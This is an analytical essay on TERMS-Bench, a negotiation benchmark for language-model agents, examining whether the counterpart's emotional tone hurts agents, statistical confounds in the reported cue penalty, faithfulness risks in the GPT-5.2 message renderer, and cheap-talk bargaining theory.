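Psychologists studied how people bargain with friendly and hostile opponents before anyone ran the same kind of test on language models. They fixed the opponent's offers in advance, varied only the emotion the opponent seemed to feel, and measured how the person bargained.

### Angry and happy buyers

Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) published three such experiments in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, and van Kleef (2004) describes them in detail in the thesis *Emotion in social conflict*. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam each sold a consignment of mobile phones by computer. They believed the buyer was another student, but a program made the buyer's offers. A seller could earn up to 760 points from the price, warranty period and length of the service contract.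 The program made the same offers to everyone and accepted a seller's demand only if it was at least as good for the buyer as the program's own next offer.

After the first, third and fifth rounds, each seller saw a note in which the buyer announced the next offer. About a third of the sellers also read an angry remark, such as "This offer makes me really angry", another third read a happy remark, and the rest read only the announcement. To make the feelings seem genuine, the experimenters told the sellers that the buyer didn't know they would see the notes.

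| Buyer's remarks | Seller's average demand | Points conceded, rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| None | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

The sellers gave up most to the angry buyer. They also reported feeling angrier themselves, but this didn't make them bargain harder.

A second experiment, with 103 students, suggests why. Participants also estimated the buyer's limits on a scale from 1 to 15, where a higher number meant a tougher buyer, and gave the angry buyer 8.27 and the happy one 7.29. When the buyer conceded slowly, sellers gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one. When the buyer conceded quickly, the figures were 208 and 166, a difference that could be due to chance. The sellers seem to have used the buyer's mood to estimate a limit they couldn't see, and relied on it most when the offers were discouraging. This misled them, because the program's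 offers were unrelated to the mood.

The third experiment complicates the lesson. Its 77 participants saw the private notes and also received messages that the buyer knowingly sent. When those messages were friendly, the average demand was 465 if the private notes were angry and 541 if they were happy. Sellers yielded most to a buyer who wrote kindly but was privately angry. When the messages were angry, the averages were 532 and 522, so the private notes no longer made a clear difference. Van Kleef's explanation is that open anger provoked fear, which drew sellers' attention away from the notes. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart openly addresses its messages to the agent, so the effect of the private notes might not carry over to those messages even if language models reacted exactly as people do.

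### What a pressing message reveals

The ideal seller in Amsterdam would have ignored the buyer's mood, but an agent in TERMS-Bench sometimes shouldn't, because tone can be evidence of the counterpart's stance.

The posture label that the renderer receives has three possible values: Concede, Hold and Pressure. Pressure tells the renderer to write with urgency or to mention a deadline. Suppose that in the second round a counterpart closes 26% of the remaining distance to its reservation price. In the settings with reliable labels, the simulator then picks Pressure with a probability of 0.407 if the counterpart is aggressive, 0.112 if it is neutral and 0.029 if it is conciliatory. If the three stances were equally likely beforehand, a Pressure label raises the probability of an aggressive counterpart from 0.33 to 0.74:

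0.407 / (0.407 + 0.112 + 0.029) ≈ 0.74

The price step is the same for all three stances in this calculation, so the increase comes from the label alone. In the fifth round the probability is 0.71, because every type of counterpart presses more as the deadline approaches. If the second-round message also has a negative sentiment label, the probability rises to about 0.91. These figures assume the agent can recover the labels from the text.

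Knowing a counterpart's stance helps predict whether it will accept an offer. The decision rule treats an agent as rigid if its last concession was smaller than 10 points on the 100-point scale. In the settings where stance matters most, when a rigid agent makes an offer that a counterpart would otherwise accept half the time, a conciliatory counterpart accepts it about 60% of the time and an aggressive one about 38% of the time.

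But the agent shouldn't concede quickly just because a message is pressing. In the same settings, if the agent has been giving up 10 points a round, an aggressive counterpart of medium urgency closes only 6% of the remaining distance with each offer, instead of the usual 16%. A concession by the agent doesn't make the counterpart's own offers move faster in any of the settings. Zhang and colleagues designed the aggressive type so that measured concessions work best against it. An agent that detects the pressure correctly and then concedes quickly may do worse than one that never reads the message.

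### Six kinds of counterpart

TERMS-Bench has six families of counterparts, which share the same formulas but use different settings. The second column below gives, for each family, the share of the remaining distance that a neutral counterpart of medium urgency closes when the agent has been conceding 10 points a round. Without those concessions, the share would be 26% in every family, so the difference from 26% shows how strongly each family reacts to them.

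| Family | Distance closed | Typical price noise, in points | Tone labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 21% | 1 | Informative |
| Taciturn | 21% | 1 | Always neutral and Hold |
| Expressive | 17% | 3 | Informative |
| Strategic | 17% | 3 | Always neutral and Hold |
| Stochastic | 19% | 8 | Weakly informative |
| Adversarial | 12% | 1 | Always negative and Pressure |

In five families, the three stances are equally likely. In the Adversarial family, 80% of counterparts are aggressive and 5% are conciliatory. The agent isn't told which family it faces.

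Like Candid and Taciturn, Expressive and Strategic are a pair with the same price and acceptance rules but different labels. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of informative tone by subtracting the average surplus share against Taciturn and Strategic counterparts from the average against Candid and Expressive ones. They call the labels cues and a negative difference a cue penalty.

All 13 models scored lower when tone was informative, whereas an agent that used tone well would score higher. Their share of the surplus fell by between 0.009 (GPT-5.4) and 0.072 (GPT-5.5), although the paper's main text gives 0.063 as the maximum. The 95% confidence interval for the loss excludes zero for nine models. Most of the models tested were leading ones in the spring of 2026, so the figures may not hold for later models.

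Zhang and colleagues conclude that "warm cues induce over-concession, pressure cues trigger brittle behavior". If they are right about warmth, the models differ from the Amsterdam students, who conceded least to the happy buyer. But an average over whole negotiations doesn't show which messages led to which offers. To find out, researchers could stop a negotiation just before the agent's turn, replace the counterpart's last message with a warm, flat or pressing version that keeps the same prices, and compare the agent's next offers. Any consistent difference would be due to the wording.

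### The same penalty without reading

The comparison between families has a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues also ran three concession formulas through the benchmark, the 30% one described earlier and two slower ones that give up 10% or 1% of the remaining distance with each offer. The formulas take no text as input, so informative tone cannot help or hurt them. Yet the same subtraction, applied to their published results, gives two of the three a penalty.

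| Evaluated agent | Surplus share lost with informative labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.072 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (the median model) | 0.044 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.009 |
| Formula conceding 10% | 0.039 |
| Formula conceding 1% | 0.033 |
| Formula conceding 30% | 0.002 |

The 10% formula lost almost as much as the median language model did. Based on the published margins of error, the losses of the 10% and 1% formulas are each more than twice their standard errors.

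The likely reason is how the simulator draws counterparts, which may have given the Candid family tougher ones. Every agent meets the same counterparts, but each family has its own set of 100 hidden counterparts, each of which appears in both kinds of episode that have a bargaining zone: ordinary ones, and ones that make the counterpart unusually urgent. With three equally likely stances, chance could easily put 38 aggressive counterparts in one family and 28 in another. The families can also differ by chance in urgency and in how harshly the counterparts open. In ordinary episodes with a bargaining zone, the 10% formula earned 0.223 against Candid counterparts and 0.311 against Taciturn ones, even though the two families follow the same rule. Grok 4.20 earned 0.540 and 0.652 in the same episodes.

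This also weakens the evidence from the fact that all 13 models lost. If each model were equally likely to gain or lose, and their results were independent, the probability that all 13 would lose would be about 1 in 8,000. But the results weren't independent, because all 13 models faced the same counterparts, so an unlucky draw in Candid would lower all their scores together. The confidence intervals for individual models allow for chance in the choice of episodes, but they treat each counterpart's two appearances as unrelated, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

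Subtracting 0.039 from every model's penalty would not isolate the effect of tone, because the effect of an unlucky draw depends on how an agent bargains. The 30% formula, for example, lost almost nothing against the same counterparts. Some of the models' losses may well be due to tone, but the comparison can't establish how much. Using the same 100 counterparts and the same random draws in both families of a pair would fix this. A formula that takes no text would then score exactly the same in both, and any gap for a language model would have to start with the messages.

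A similar difficulty applies to the two remaining families, Adversarial and Stochastic. Most models did worst against Adversarial counterparts and fairly well against Stochastic ones, which Zhang and colleagues take as further evidence that tone hurts agents more than noise does. But the 10% formula also did worse against Adversarial counterparts, earning 0.25 compared with 0.36 against Stochastic ones. The 30% formula did about equally well against both.

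Noise can help the agent. When a random draw would make the counterpart retract part of an earlier concession, the simulator leaves the counterpart's price unchanged. A draw that increases the concession applies in full, up to the counterpart's reservation price. Large noise therefore tends to speed up the counterpart's concessions, regardless of how its messages are worded.

### Real product prices

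Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 of the models, using real product prices from the Amazon price histories that Xia and colleagues had collected. The agent now saw a description of the item, its average price and its historical price range. The counterpart followed the same formulas as before.

The cue penalty shrank for all 11 models, typically by 0.040. It fell from 0.063 to 0.021 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.063 to 0.029 for Grok 4.20, and from 0.072 to 0.004 for GPT-5.5. Eight of the 11 still did worse with informative labels. Individually, only the changes for GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o-mini are clearly distinguishable from zero.

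The paper's explanation is that a visible market price gives the agent a reference point, so it relies less on the counterpart's tone. This is plausible, and a human buyer who has looked up the going rate might also care less about a seller's impatience. But if the original penalty came partly from an unlucky draw of counterparts, a different mix would shrink it for all the models at once.

The change of scale also altered how the counterpart reacted. The decision rule measures the agent's concessions as a fraction of the permitted price range, which was always 100 in the standard episodes but had a median of $1,694 in the product episodes. The bargaining zone was only slightly wider than before, with a median of $28.80. A $20 concession is only about 1% of the median price range, so an aggressive Candid counterpart would hardly slow down, whereas a 10-point concession in the standard episodes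 cuts its pace by more than half. An agent that gave in to a pressing message would still lose the $20, but it would no longer make the counterpart much more stubborn. This alone could reduce the penalty, even if agents paid as much attention to tone as before.

### Switching the messages off

Comparing families varies what the messages convey. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the messages. They had three models negotiate without messages against all six families, in ordinary episodes with a bargaining zone, and compared the results ("voice off") with those from the main benchmark ("voice on").

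| Model | Voice on | Voice off | Gain without messages | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.036 | −0.001 to 0.070 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.588 | 0.630 | 0.042 | 0.006 to 0.079 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.188 | 0.216 | 0.028 | −0.008 to 0.066 |

All three models had higher surplus shares without messages, but only Grok's interval for the gain excludes zero. In a zone 33 points wide, like the one in Claude's episode, a gain of 0.036 improves the price by about 1.2 points. Claude and Grok closed about as many deals as before, so their gains came from better prices. Among completed deals only, both gained 0.040, and both intervals exclude zero.

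The two conditions did not use matched episodes. Each model played 600 episodes with messages and 240 without, or 230 in Claude's case. The intervals allow for chance differences between the two sets. But if the smaller set contained easier counterparts, all three models would have benefited, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the concession formulas could also serve as a check. Removing the messages can't affect its decisions, so if it also scored higher on the smaller set, that set was easier.

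According to Zhang and colleagues' description of the interface, agents never see the labels, and with voice off they receive only prices and actions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the messages as a whole and can't separate a reaction to the wording from a reaction to the label behind it. But Zhang and colleagues write that agents over-respond to the wording of cues "they would already partially over-respond to in their categorical form", as if the agents could still see the labels when the messages were off.

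#### The exception in the Strategic family

In five of the six families, all three models did at least as well without messages. The exception was Strategic, where Claude did worse by 0.032 and GPT-4o-mini by 0.010 without them. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a built-in check on the experiment. They argue that messages are the only informative signal in this family, so the dip proves agents can use messages when they need them.

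The argument doesn't fit the design, because strategic counterparts always have the labels neutral and Hold, so the renderer gets no information about their stance from the labels. The agent can see the action and the price without the message. Taciturn counterparts have the same constant labels, and no model did worse against them when the messages were removed.

The dip of 0.032 is also too small to need an explanation. It comes from comparing 100 episodes with 40, and Claude's results vary enough between episodes that the standard error of the difference is about 0.046, so the dip is only 0.7 standard errors. Even one of the largest gains, Grok's 0.075 against Candid counterparts when the messages were removed, is only about 1.5 standard errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing messages helps most where tone is most expressive, but these differences are too small to confirm that.

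#### An unchanged ranking of three

Claude stayed ahead of Grok, and Grok ahead of GPT-4o-mini, in both conditions. With messages on, Claude led Grok by 0.08 and Grok led GPT-4o-mini by 0.40, so changes of about 0.04 were unlikely to reverse the order. Changes of that size could still reorder models with closer scores.

Scores on the full leaderboard are much closer together, with seven of the 13 models averaging surplus shares between 0.597 and 0.640. If messages lower some of those models' shares by 0.04 and don't affect the others, removing the messages could change the order in the middle of the table. That could affect a choice between Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not one between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini.

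#### Why there was little to lose

Removing tone did not hurt the agents, possibly because they had learned little from it. During each negotiation, the agents estimated the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance. Removing the messages changed the average error of these estimates by less than 0.011, while typical errors in the main benchmark were between 0.21 and 0.27.

The agents were especially poor at recognising stance. Across all families, the ten models with detailed results were right between 38.9% and 45.8% of the time. Always guessing "aggressive" would be right about 41% of the time, because the Adversarial family contains so many aggressive counterparts. In Candid and Expressive, correctly recognising a single sentiment label and guessing the stance from that label alone would be right about 66% of the time.

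Better information about the counterpart didn't help much either. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type in every round, calculated from its prices, actions and labels. This closed 18% of the gap to a near-optimal policy for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. Reading tone perfectly would therefore help these agents only modestly unless they also learned to use what they read to make better offers.

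### Telling GPT-5 about its opponent

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched episodes by having each model meet the same hidden counterparts every time. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini with and without messages and varied how much the instructions revealed about the counterpart. Each combination covered 720 episodes, about 480 of them with a bargaining zone.

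| What the instructions revealed | GPT-5's gain without messages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 |
| The formulas of the decision rule | 0.037 |
| The formulas and the counterpart's family | 0.023 |
| The formulas, family, urgency and stance | 0.021 |

When nothing was revealed, GPT-5 earned 0.522 with messages and 0.558 without them. This is better evidence than the three-model comparison because easier counterparts can't explain the gap. However, the four gains aren't independent confirmations, since they come from the same model and counterparts.

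In the last row, GPT-5 knows the counterpart's stance, so a friendly or hostile message can no longer make it misjudge that stance. If misjudgement were the only cause of the gap, the gap should disappear. It shrinks to 0.021, which may mean that the messages also distract GPT-5 or put pressure on it. But the 95% margin on GPT-5's score without messages is about 0.024 in this condition, so the remaining gap could also be due to chance.

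The researchers also tried revealing the counterpart's reservation price to the agent. The agent then only has to offer a price just inside that limit and has little left to infer from tone. Without messages, GPT-5 took about 0.97 of the bargaining zone in this condition.

GPT-4o-mini scored higher with messages than without them in all four conditions in the table, the opposite of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may use the text to partly make up for inferences it can't make from prices. But GPT-4o-mini had scored higher without messages in the three-model experiment, where models were also told nothing about the counterpart. That experiment left out the episodes with unusually urgent counterparts, but nothing suggests that urgency would reverse the effect. The simpler explanation is that messages make little difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores and both results are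 mostly noise.

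## How the rendering model can add or reveal information

In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.2 generates only the wording of the counterpart's messages. But if it invented a deadline or hinted at a lower price, an agent would be reacting partly to something that was not part of the simulator's decision.

### What the renderer receives

For each message, TERMS-Bench fills in a form and sends it to the renderer. The form contains:

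- the counterpart's role, a short description of the item, and the current and maximum round numbers
- the conversation so far and the agent's latest message
- the act and, for an offer, the price
- the sentiment and posture labels
- optional style settings for aggressiveness, verbosity and politeness

The form has no field for the counterpart's reservation price, urgency or stance. Leaving them out is safer than telling GPT-5.2 to keep them secret, because it can't reveal information it never received. An agent that tricked GPT-5.2 into printing the whole form would learn the tone labels but not the reservation price. However, Zhang and colleagues don't explain what determines the style settings. If an aggressive stance raised the aggressiveness setting, a Taciturn counterpart's messages would reveal the stance that its constant labels are meant to hide.

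Under its instructions, GPT-5.2 must keep the act unchanged, copy the price exactly, and never mention hidden information or the simulator. The instructions also include the rule "Never introduce new numbers, constraints, deadlines, or factual claims". Each message should be one to three sentences long and, except on the opening turn, respond briefly to the agent's last message.

If GPT-5.2 returns an error, an empty reply or text that the program can't parse, the simulator sends a stock sentence such as "I can offer this at $70" or "I'm ending the negotiation." These sentences ignore the tone labels, so a hostile counterpart may sound neutral for one round. The agent would still receive a fluent message with the wrong price, because the published procedure has no step that compares the text with the act.

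The simulator also stores every message under a digital fingerprint computed from the renderer's name, its instructions, the completed form and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When the same combination occurs again, it reuses the exact stored text. This makes repeated runs identical as long as the agent also behaves the same way, but it also repeats any mistakes in the stored text.

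Even with caching, different agents usually get different messages, because the form includes the conversation and one changed word from the agent produces a new fingerprint and a new reply. But in the 900 of 1,800 episodes that the counterpart opens, every agent that uses the same cache reads the same first message, because no conversation exists yet and the price doesn't depend on the agent.

### Four leaks

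Suppose a simulated seller needs at least 40 and the evaluated buyer can pay up to 90. The decision rule has just set an offer of 70, which would give the buyer 0.40 of the bargaining zone. If the seller is neutral and moderately urgent, and the buyer hasn't been conceding, the next offer will be about 62, which would give the buyer 0.56. The messages below are invented, not quoted from the logs.

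Altered content contradicts the act or price, as in "I can do 70, or 65 if you take it now." A buyer that accepts will still pay 70, though it could notice the conflict because it also receives the price in a separate field. If it bids 65 instead, the published formula gives about a 75% chance of acceptance in the third round, and the buyer would get 0.50. A rendering error can therefore raise an agent's score as well as lower it.

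When the rendering model adds content, the message conveys the correct act and price but also makes a claim that has no basis in the simulation. An example is "I can offer 70, but another buyer is coming at five," in a simulation with no other buyer and no clock. A buyer that believes the claim and accepts 70 loses about 0.16 compared with waiting one more round.

An implied commitment is a statement about future moves that the decision rule doesn't follow. GPT-5.2 might write "70 is my final offer" even though the rule will offer 62 in the next round. Such bluffs are realistic, since people make them too, but their frequency depends on how GPT-5.2 tends to write rather than on a setting the designers chose. Agents also can't learn to discount them over time, because each standard episode starts afresh. Taciturn and Strategic counterparts may be especially prone to these bluffs, because their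 posture label is always Hold, which calls for firm phrasing, even though their prices usually keep moving.

The fourth leak is an echo, in which the reply repeats the agent's own framing. Suppose the buyer guesses, "I know you need to sell this month", and the renderer answers, "With the month running out, I can let it go for 70." The reply confirms the guess, so the buyer may raise its estimate of the seller's urgency, which the simulator sampled before the talks began. This can happen even though the renderer arguably added no fact that the buyer hadn't already supplied.

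Direct questions cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve GPT-5's negotiating instructions, and the resulting instructions included advice to ask about the counterpart's constraints. The renderer has no information about those constraints, so it can only evade the question or invent an answer. The optimisation could not reveal this problem because it ran with the counterpart's messages switched off.

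### Pressure without a deadline

The Pressure label calls for urgency or a deadline, but the renderer's rules forbid new deadlines. In the last rounds, GPT-5.2 can satisfy both by writing "we're nearly out of time", which is true given the round number and limit shown on the form. This reveals nothing because the agent also knows both numbers.

Early in the talks, no deadline is close. The published formulas give these probabilities for the posture label on a counterpart's opening message, in the settings with reliable labels:

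| Stance | Concede | Hold | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Neutral | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Aggressive | 13% | 43% | 44% |

Nearly half of aggressive counterparts open with a Pressure label, even though almost the whole negotiation is still ahead. In the Adversarial family, every message has a Pressure label. GPT-5.2 can either write something vague, such as "I'd like to settle this quickly", or break the rule by inventing a reason for the hurry.

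Even the vague version can mislead, because an agent may take it as a sign that the counterpart is urgent. The Pressure label is evidence of an aggressive stance, and aggressive counterparts concede slowly, while urgent counterparts in TERMS-Bench concede faster and accept more readily. The formula for the posture label doesn't include urgency. If anything, urgent counterparts are slightly less likely to get a Pressure label, because they make larger concessions, which lower the chance of that label.

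In the example above, a buyer that inferred high urgency might expect the seller's price to fall from 70 to about 59. If the seller were instead aggressive with medium urgency, it would offer about 65, and the buyer would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a sentence it had read correctly.

The Concede label has a milder version of this problem. Two-thirds of conciliatory counterparts open with this label, before they have conceded anything. The renderer may then write "there's some room to move here", which is a statement about later prices, though it has no information about them.

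Designers could avoid much of this by defining each label more narrowly. For example, Pressure could mean using an impatient tone without mentioning any time limit except the number of rounds left. The published instructions name the three labels but don't define them.

### Changing the tone without changing the content

In data-to-text generation, where a model turns structured data into sentences, researchers call a text faithful if it accurately reflects its input. *SCOPE* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to determine whether a text is faithful. A renderer has an easier task than most such systems because its input is one act, one price and two labels. The labels make the task harder, though, because the renderer has to express a mood without adding a reason for it.

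A language model can add information when it rewrites a text. *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score chatbot answers, used a language model to rewrite texts so that only one attribute, such as sentiment, would change. One text asked whether the reader wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked about folding them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original question had no clear sentiment to change, so the model attached feelings to the two options. Until the researchers told it not to, the model also often answered questions instead of rewriting them.

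A plain offer of 70 has no clear sentiment either. To make it negative, GPT-5.2 might write "It's 70, and I'm tired of these lowball bids", which adds a judgement about the buyer's offers. The buyer agent may then raise its bid because of the judgement rather than the tone.

Changing the model instead of the text can still alter details that were meant to stay the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) edited a model's stored knowledge of where the Louvre is and regenerated 75 sentences about the museum. The new sentences were mostly similar in meaning to the originals, but unrelated details had changed along with the location.

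In the episodes based on Amazon products, the permitted price range is so wide that a seller with a limit of about $120 could open at nearly $800, going by the median figures and average settings. GPT-5.2 would then have to state a price that it may recognise as absurd, and might add an excuse for it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) examines this kind of conflict between a model's input and its knowledge. One of its tests adds an instruction to express the claims exactly as given and not correct them. A renderer's instructions could include a similar line.

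*VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models that grade texts, divides the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the content being graded, and other side effects. It advises that checks don't need to remove every error, as long as the unintended effects stay small compared with the intended one.

In TERMS-Bench, the intended effects are small. Suppose an invented rival buyer made an agent accept too early in 5% of episodes and lose 0.16 of the surplus each time. The agent's average surplus share would fall by 0.008, which is less than a fifth of the median model's cue penalty but almost as large as GPT-5.4's. Such errors also wouldn't cancel out when researchers compare Candid with Taciturn counterparts, because Taciturn counterparts never get a Pressure label and invented deadlines would therefore probably be more common in the Candid messages.

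### One renderer for thirteen agents

GPT-5.2 comes from OpenAI, which also developed three of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Models from the same company may share habits of phrasing, so these three might interpret GPT-5.2's hints more easily. The published results show no consistent advantage. GPT-5.4 had the smallest cue penalty and GPT-5.5 the largest, while GPT-4o-mini was close to the median. This is weak evidence because differences between the counterparts in each family also affect the penalty.

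An agent and a renderer can be a good match even if they come from different companies. An agent that takes every statement literally would do badly with a renderer that bluffs often, and an agent that asks many questions would give GPT-5.2 more chances to invent answers.

Researchers could test for this by running the same agents with a second renderer. Suppose one model scores 0.64 and another 0.61 with GPT-5.2 as the renderer. If both scores fall by 0.04 with the second renderer, its messages are harder to handle but affect both models equally. If the scores become 0.60 and 0.62, the models' ranking depends on the renderer.

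The test would need many episodes. With the 1,200 episodes that have a bargaining zone, each model's average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.015. The change in the gap between two models would have a margin of about 0.03 if the four runs were independent. Using the same counterparts and random draws in every run should reduce that margin, but small advantages would still be hard to detect.

A second renderer may also make different kinds of mistakes. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compared models that describe tables in words and found that they differed in both the types and frequency of their errors. One renderer might invent deadlines while another misstates prices, so similar average scores wouldn't show that both were faithful.

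### Checking the messages

Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with a second renderer or any of the three checks described below. Their comparison of runs with and without messages doesn't show whether the text was accurate. They describe an optional check for messages that reveal private information, but it covers only the evaluated agent's messages and can depend on simple text matching.

The easiest first check is to compare each message with its act automatically. The simulator logs every episode in full, so this would require no new negotiations. A program can confirm that the message contains the right price and flag any other number that hasn't already appeared in the conversation. This would catch "or 65 if you take it now", but not an invented rival buyer or a false claim that an offer is final.

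A language model could check messages for such errors. The judge's instructions in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* list several kinds, including unsupported, contradicted and omitted claims. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a stricter test for a related task, in which a model had to replace one value in a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. A second model rejected any edit that added material, such as changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends". A similar test for a renderer would reject a message that turned an offer of 70 into "70 if you pay today".

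The judge will make mistakes too, so people should read a random sample of messages. If they read 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Designers could also run the comparison before the agent sees each message, and send a stock sentence instead if the message fails.

Fixed templates would prevent most of this problem. An offer can have nine combinations of sentiment and posture labels, so five wordings for each would require 45 sentences, few enough for a person to check by hand. The templates would still convey tone, but they wouldn't include a made-up rival buyer or repeat the agent's guesses. However, they also couldn't respond to what the agent says, and a model might notice the repetition.

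Templates would also help researchers identify the cause of an effect, because they could run the same episodes with no messages, with one plain sentence for each act, and with GPT-5.2's messages. A difference between the first two conditions would show that adding even plain text matters. A difference between the last two would show the effect of everything GPT-5.2 adds, including tone.

A final check is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict the counterpart's hidden type. One version would use only the acts, prices and labels, and another would also use the messages. If the second predicted stance or urgency better in new episodes, the messages would be revealing extra information. Both versions need the labels from all earlier rounds, because the renderer's input includes the conversation so far, and an earlier tone may carry over into a later message.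 The Taciturn and Strategic families would be the best ones to test first, since their labels never change.

If the renderer's form contains only what the main fields suggest, the two versions should do equally well. A clear difference would point to a bug or to the unexplained style settings. But a classifier can detect only true information about the hidden type. If GPT-5.2 mentioned a rival buyer equally often for every type of seller, the messages would pass this check but could still mislead every agent that read them.

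## When the wording is itself a strategic move

Even a renderer that made no mistakes could only describe a decision the counterpart had already made. In ordinary bargaining, people also use words to change the other side's decision, which they can't do with a counterpart that reads only prices.

### The argument for adding the words last

The case for writing messages after the decision has two premises and a conclusion:

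- The result of a negotiation depends only on economic acts. A party gains from the agreed price, and gains nothing if someone walks away.
- A message is not an economic act.
- Designers can therefore add messages after the acts without losing anything.

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues let agents use messages to justify offers, ask for information or signal constraints, but they calculate the score from the decisions and prices alone. Messages can still affect the score if a negotiator chooses an act in response to one.

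Let *u* be a party's gain, *A* the acts and *M* the messages. The scoring formula, *u*(*A*), doesn't contain *M*. But if a listener reads the messages before acting, the acts depend on *M* and the gain is *u*(*A*(*M*)), so deleting the messages can change the gain.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same point against economists who dismiss conversation as irrelevant. Cheap talk is communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. It has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but it affects payoffs indirectly because people respond to it.

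The missing premise is true of the simulated counterpart, because its designers wrote the decision rule that way, but not of the evaluated agent, which reads messages before it acts. It would also be false of most human buyers and sellers.

### When a listener should believe costless talk

Even when a claim has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it, the speaker may have reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally. Rayco would like to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, she can say how able she is, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

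Between these extremes, a message can convey part of the truth. Suppose Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and she always wants Rayco to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. If she reported an exact number, she would add 10. If Rayco subtracted 10 to compensate, she would add 20.

A vaguer report can be honest. Suppose Sally says only whether her ability is below or above 30. Rayco then estimates it at 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If her ability is exactly 30, she would like Rayco to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so she has no preference between the two reports. If her ability is lower, she prefers the estimate of 15, and if it is higher, she prefers 65, so she never has a reason to lie.

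More generally, if Sally wants to exaggerate by *b* points, the boundary *x* has to make her indifferent between the two midpoints:

*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (100 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 50 − 2*b*

At *b* = 10 the boundary is 30. At *b* = 25 it reaches zero, and reports are no longer informative. A smaller *b* allows more and narrower ranges. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the general theory in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showing that, under standard assumptions, the informed party always in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem still holds.

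Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring talk completely is also always consistent with rationality. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker may as well babble, and the listener is then right to ignore the babble. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when two people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie.

The decision rule that sets the prices in TERMS-Bench ignores the agent's messages. The agent isn't told this, and its instructions say that the counterpart can see its messages, although only the renderer receives them.

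The tone of a TERMS-Bench counterpart can be informative, but the counterpart never uses it strategically. The simulator draws the tone labels from formulas that don't depend on how the agent will react, so an aggressive seller never fakes friendliness to get a better price. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a sensible listener asks "Why would she want me to think that?", but this counterpart has no such motive for an agent to discover.

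### A claim that changes which deals happen

*Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) describes a sale in which the seller names a price and the buyer accepts if the item is worth at least that much to them. Without communication, the two sides typically gain less in total than they could, because a seller who doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer will sometimes ask too much and lose a sale that would have benefited both.

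Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found that a claim about eagerness can be informative, although every buyer wants a low price and would claim to have little money. A party that claims to have little interest in a deal may get a better price, but it also risks ending the talks. Someone with a lot to gain is less willing to take that risk, so the other side can learn from the claim even though the words don't directly change either side's payoff.

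Suppose a seller can offer an item at a full price of 80 or a sale price of 60. The item is worth 100 to half of buyers, the keen ones, and 65 to the rest. Among sellers, 40% need at least 50 and the other 60% need at least 70. Neither side knows the other's number.

When buyers and sellers can't talk, every seller asks 80. A seller who needs 50 gains 30 from the half of buyers who accept, or 15 on average. Asking 60 would bring only 10. A seller who needs 70 would lose money by selling at 60. Half of all meetings end in a sale, and buyers with a limit of 65 never buy, although two in five sellers could profitably sell to them at 60.

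Now suppose the buyer speaks first and sellers believe what the buyer says. A seller who needs at least 70 and hears that the buyer can't go above 65 leaves, because no price would suit both. The table shows what a keen buyer gains from each claim.

| Keen buyer's claim | Seller who needs 50 (40%) | Seller who needs 70 (60%) | Keen buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm keen to buy" | Asks 80, buyer gains 20 | Asks 80, buyer gains 20 | 20 |
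| "I can't go above 65" | Asks 60, buyer gains 40 | Leaves, buyer gains 0 | 16 |

A keen buyer does better by being honest. So does a buyer with a limit of 65, who would be quoted 80, more than they can accept, if they claimed to be keen. Sellers are therefore right to believe what both buyers say. The share of meetings that end in a sale rises from 50% to 70%, so that every sale worth making takes place, and the average gain of a seller who needs 50 rises from 15 to 20.

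The result depends on how many sellers would leave. If 60% of them needed only 50, a keen buyer would gain 24 on average by lying and 20 by telling the truth. Sellers could no longer trust the claim, and the extra sales would disappear.

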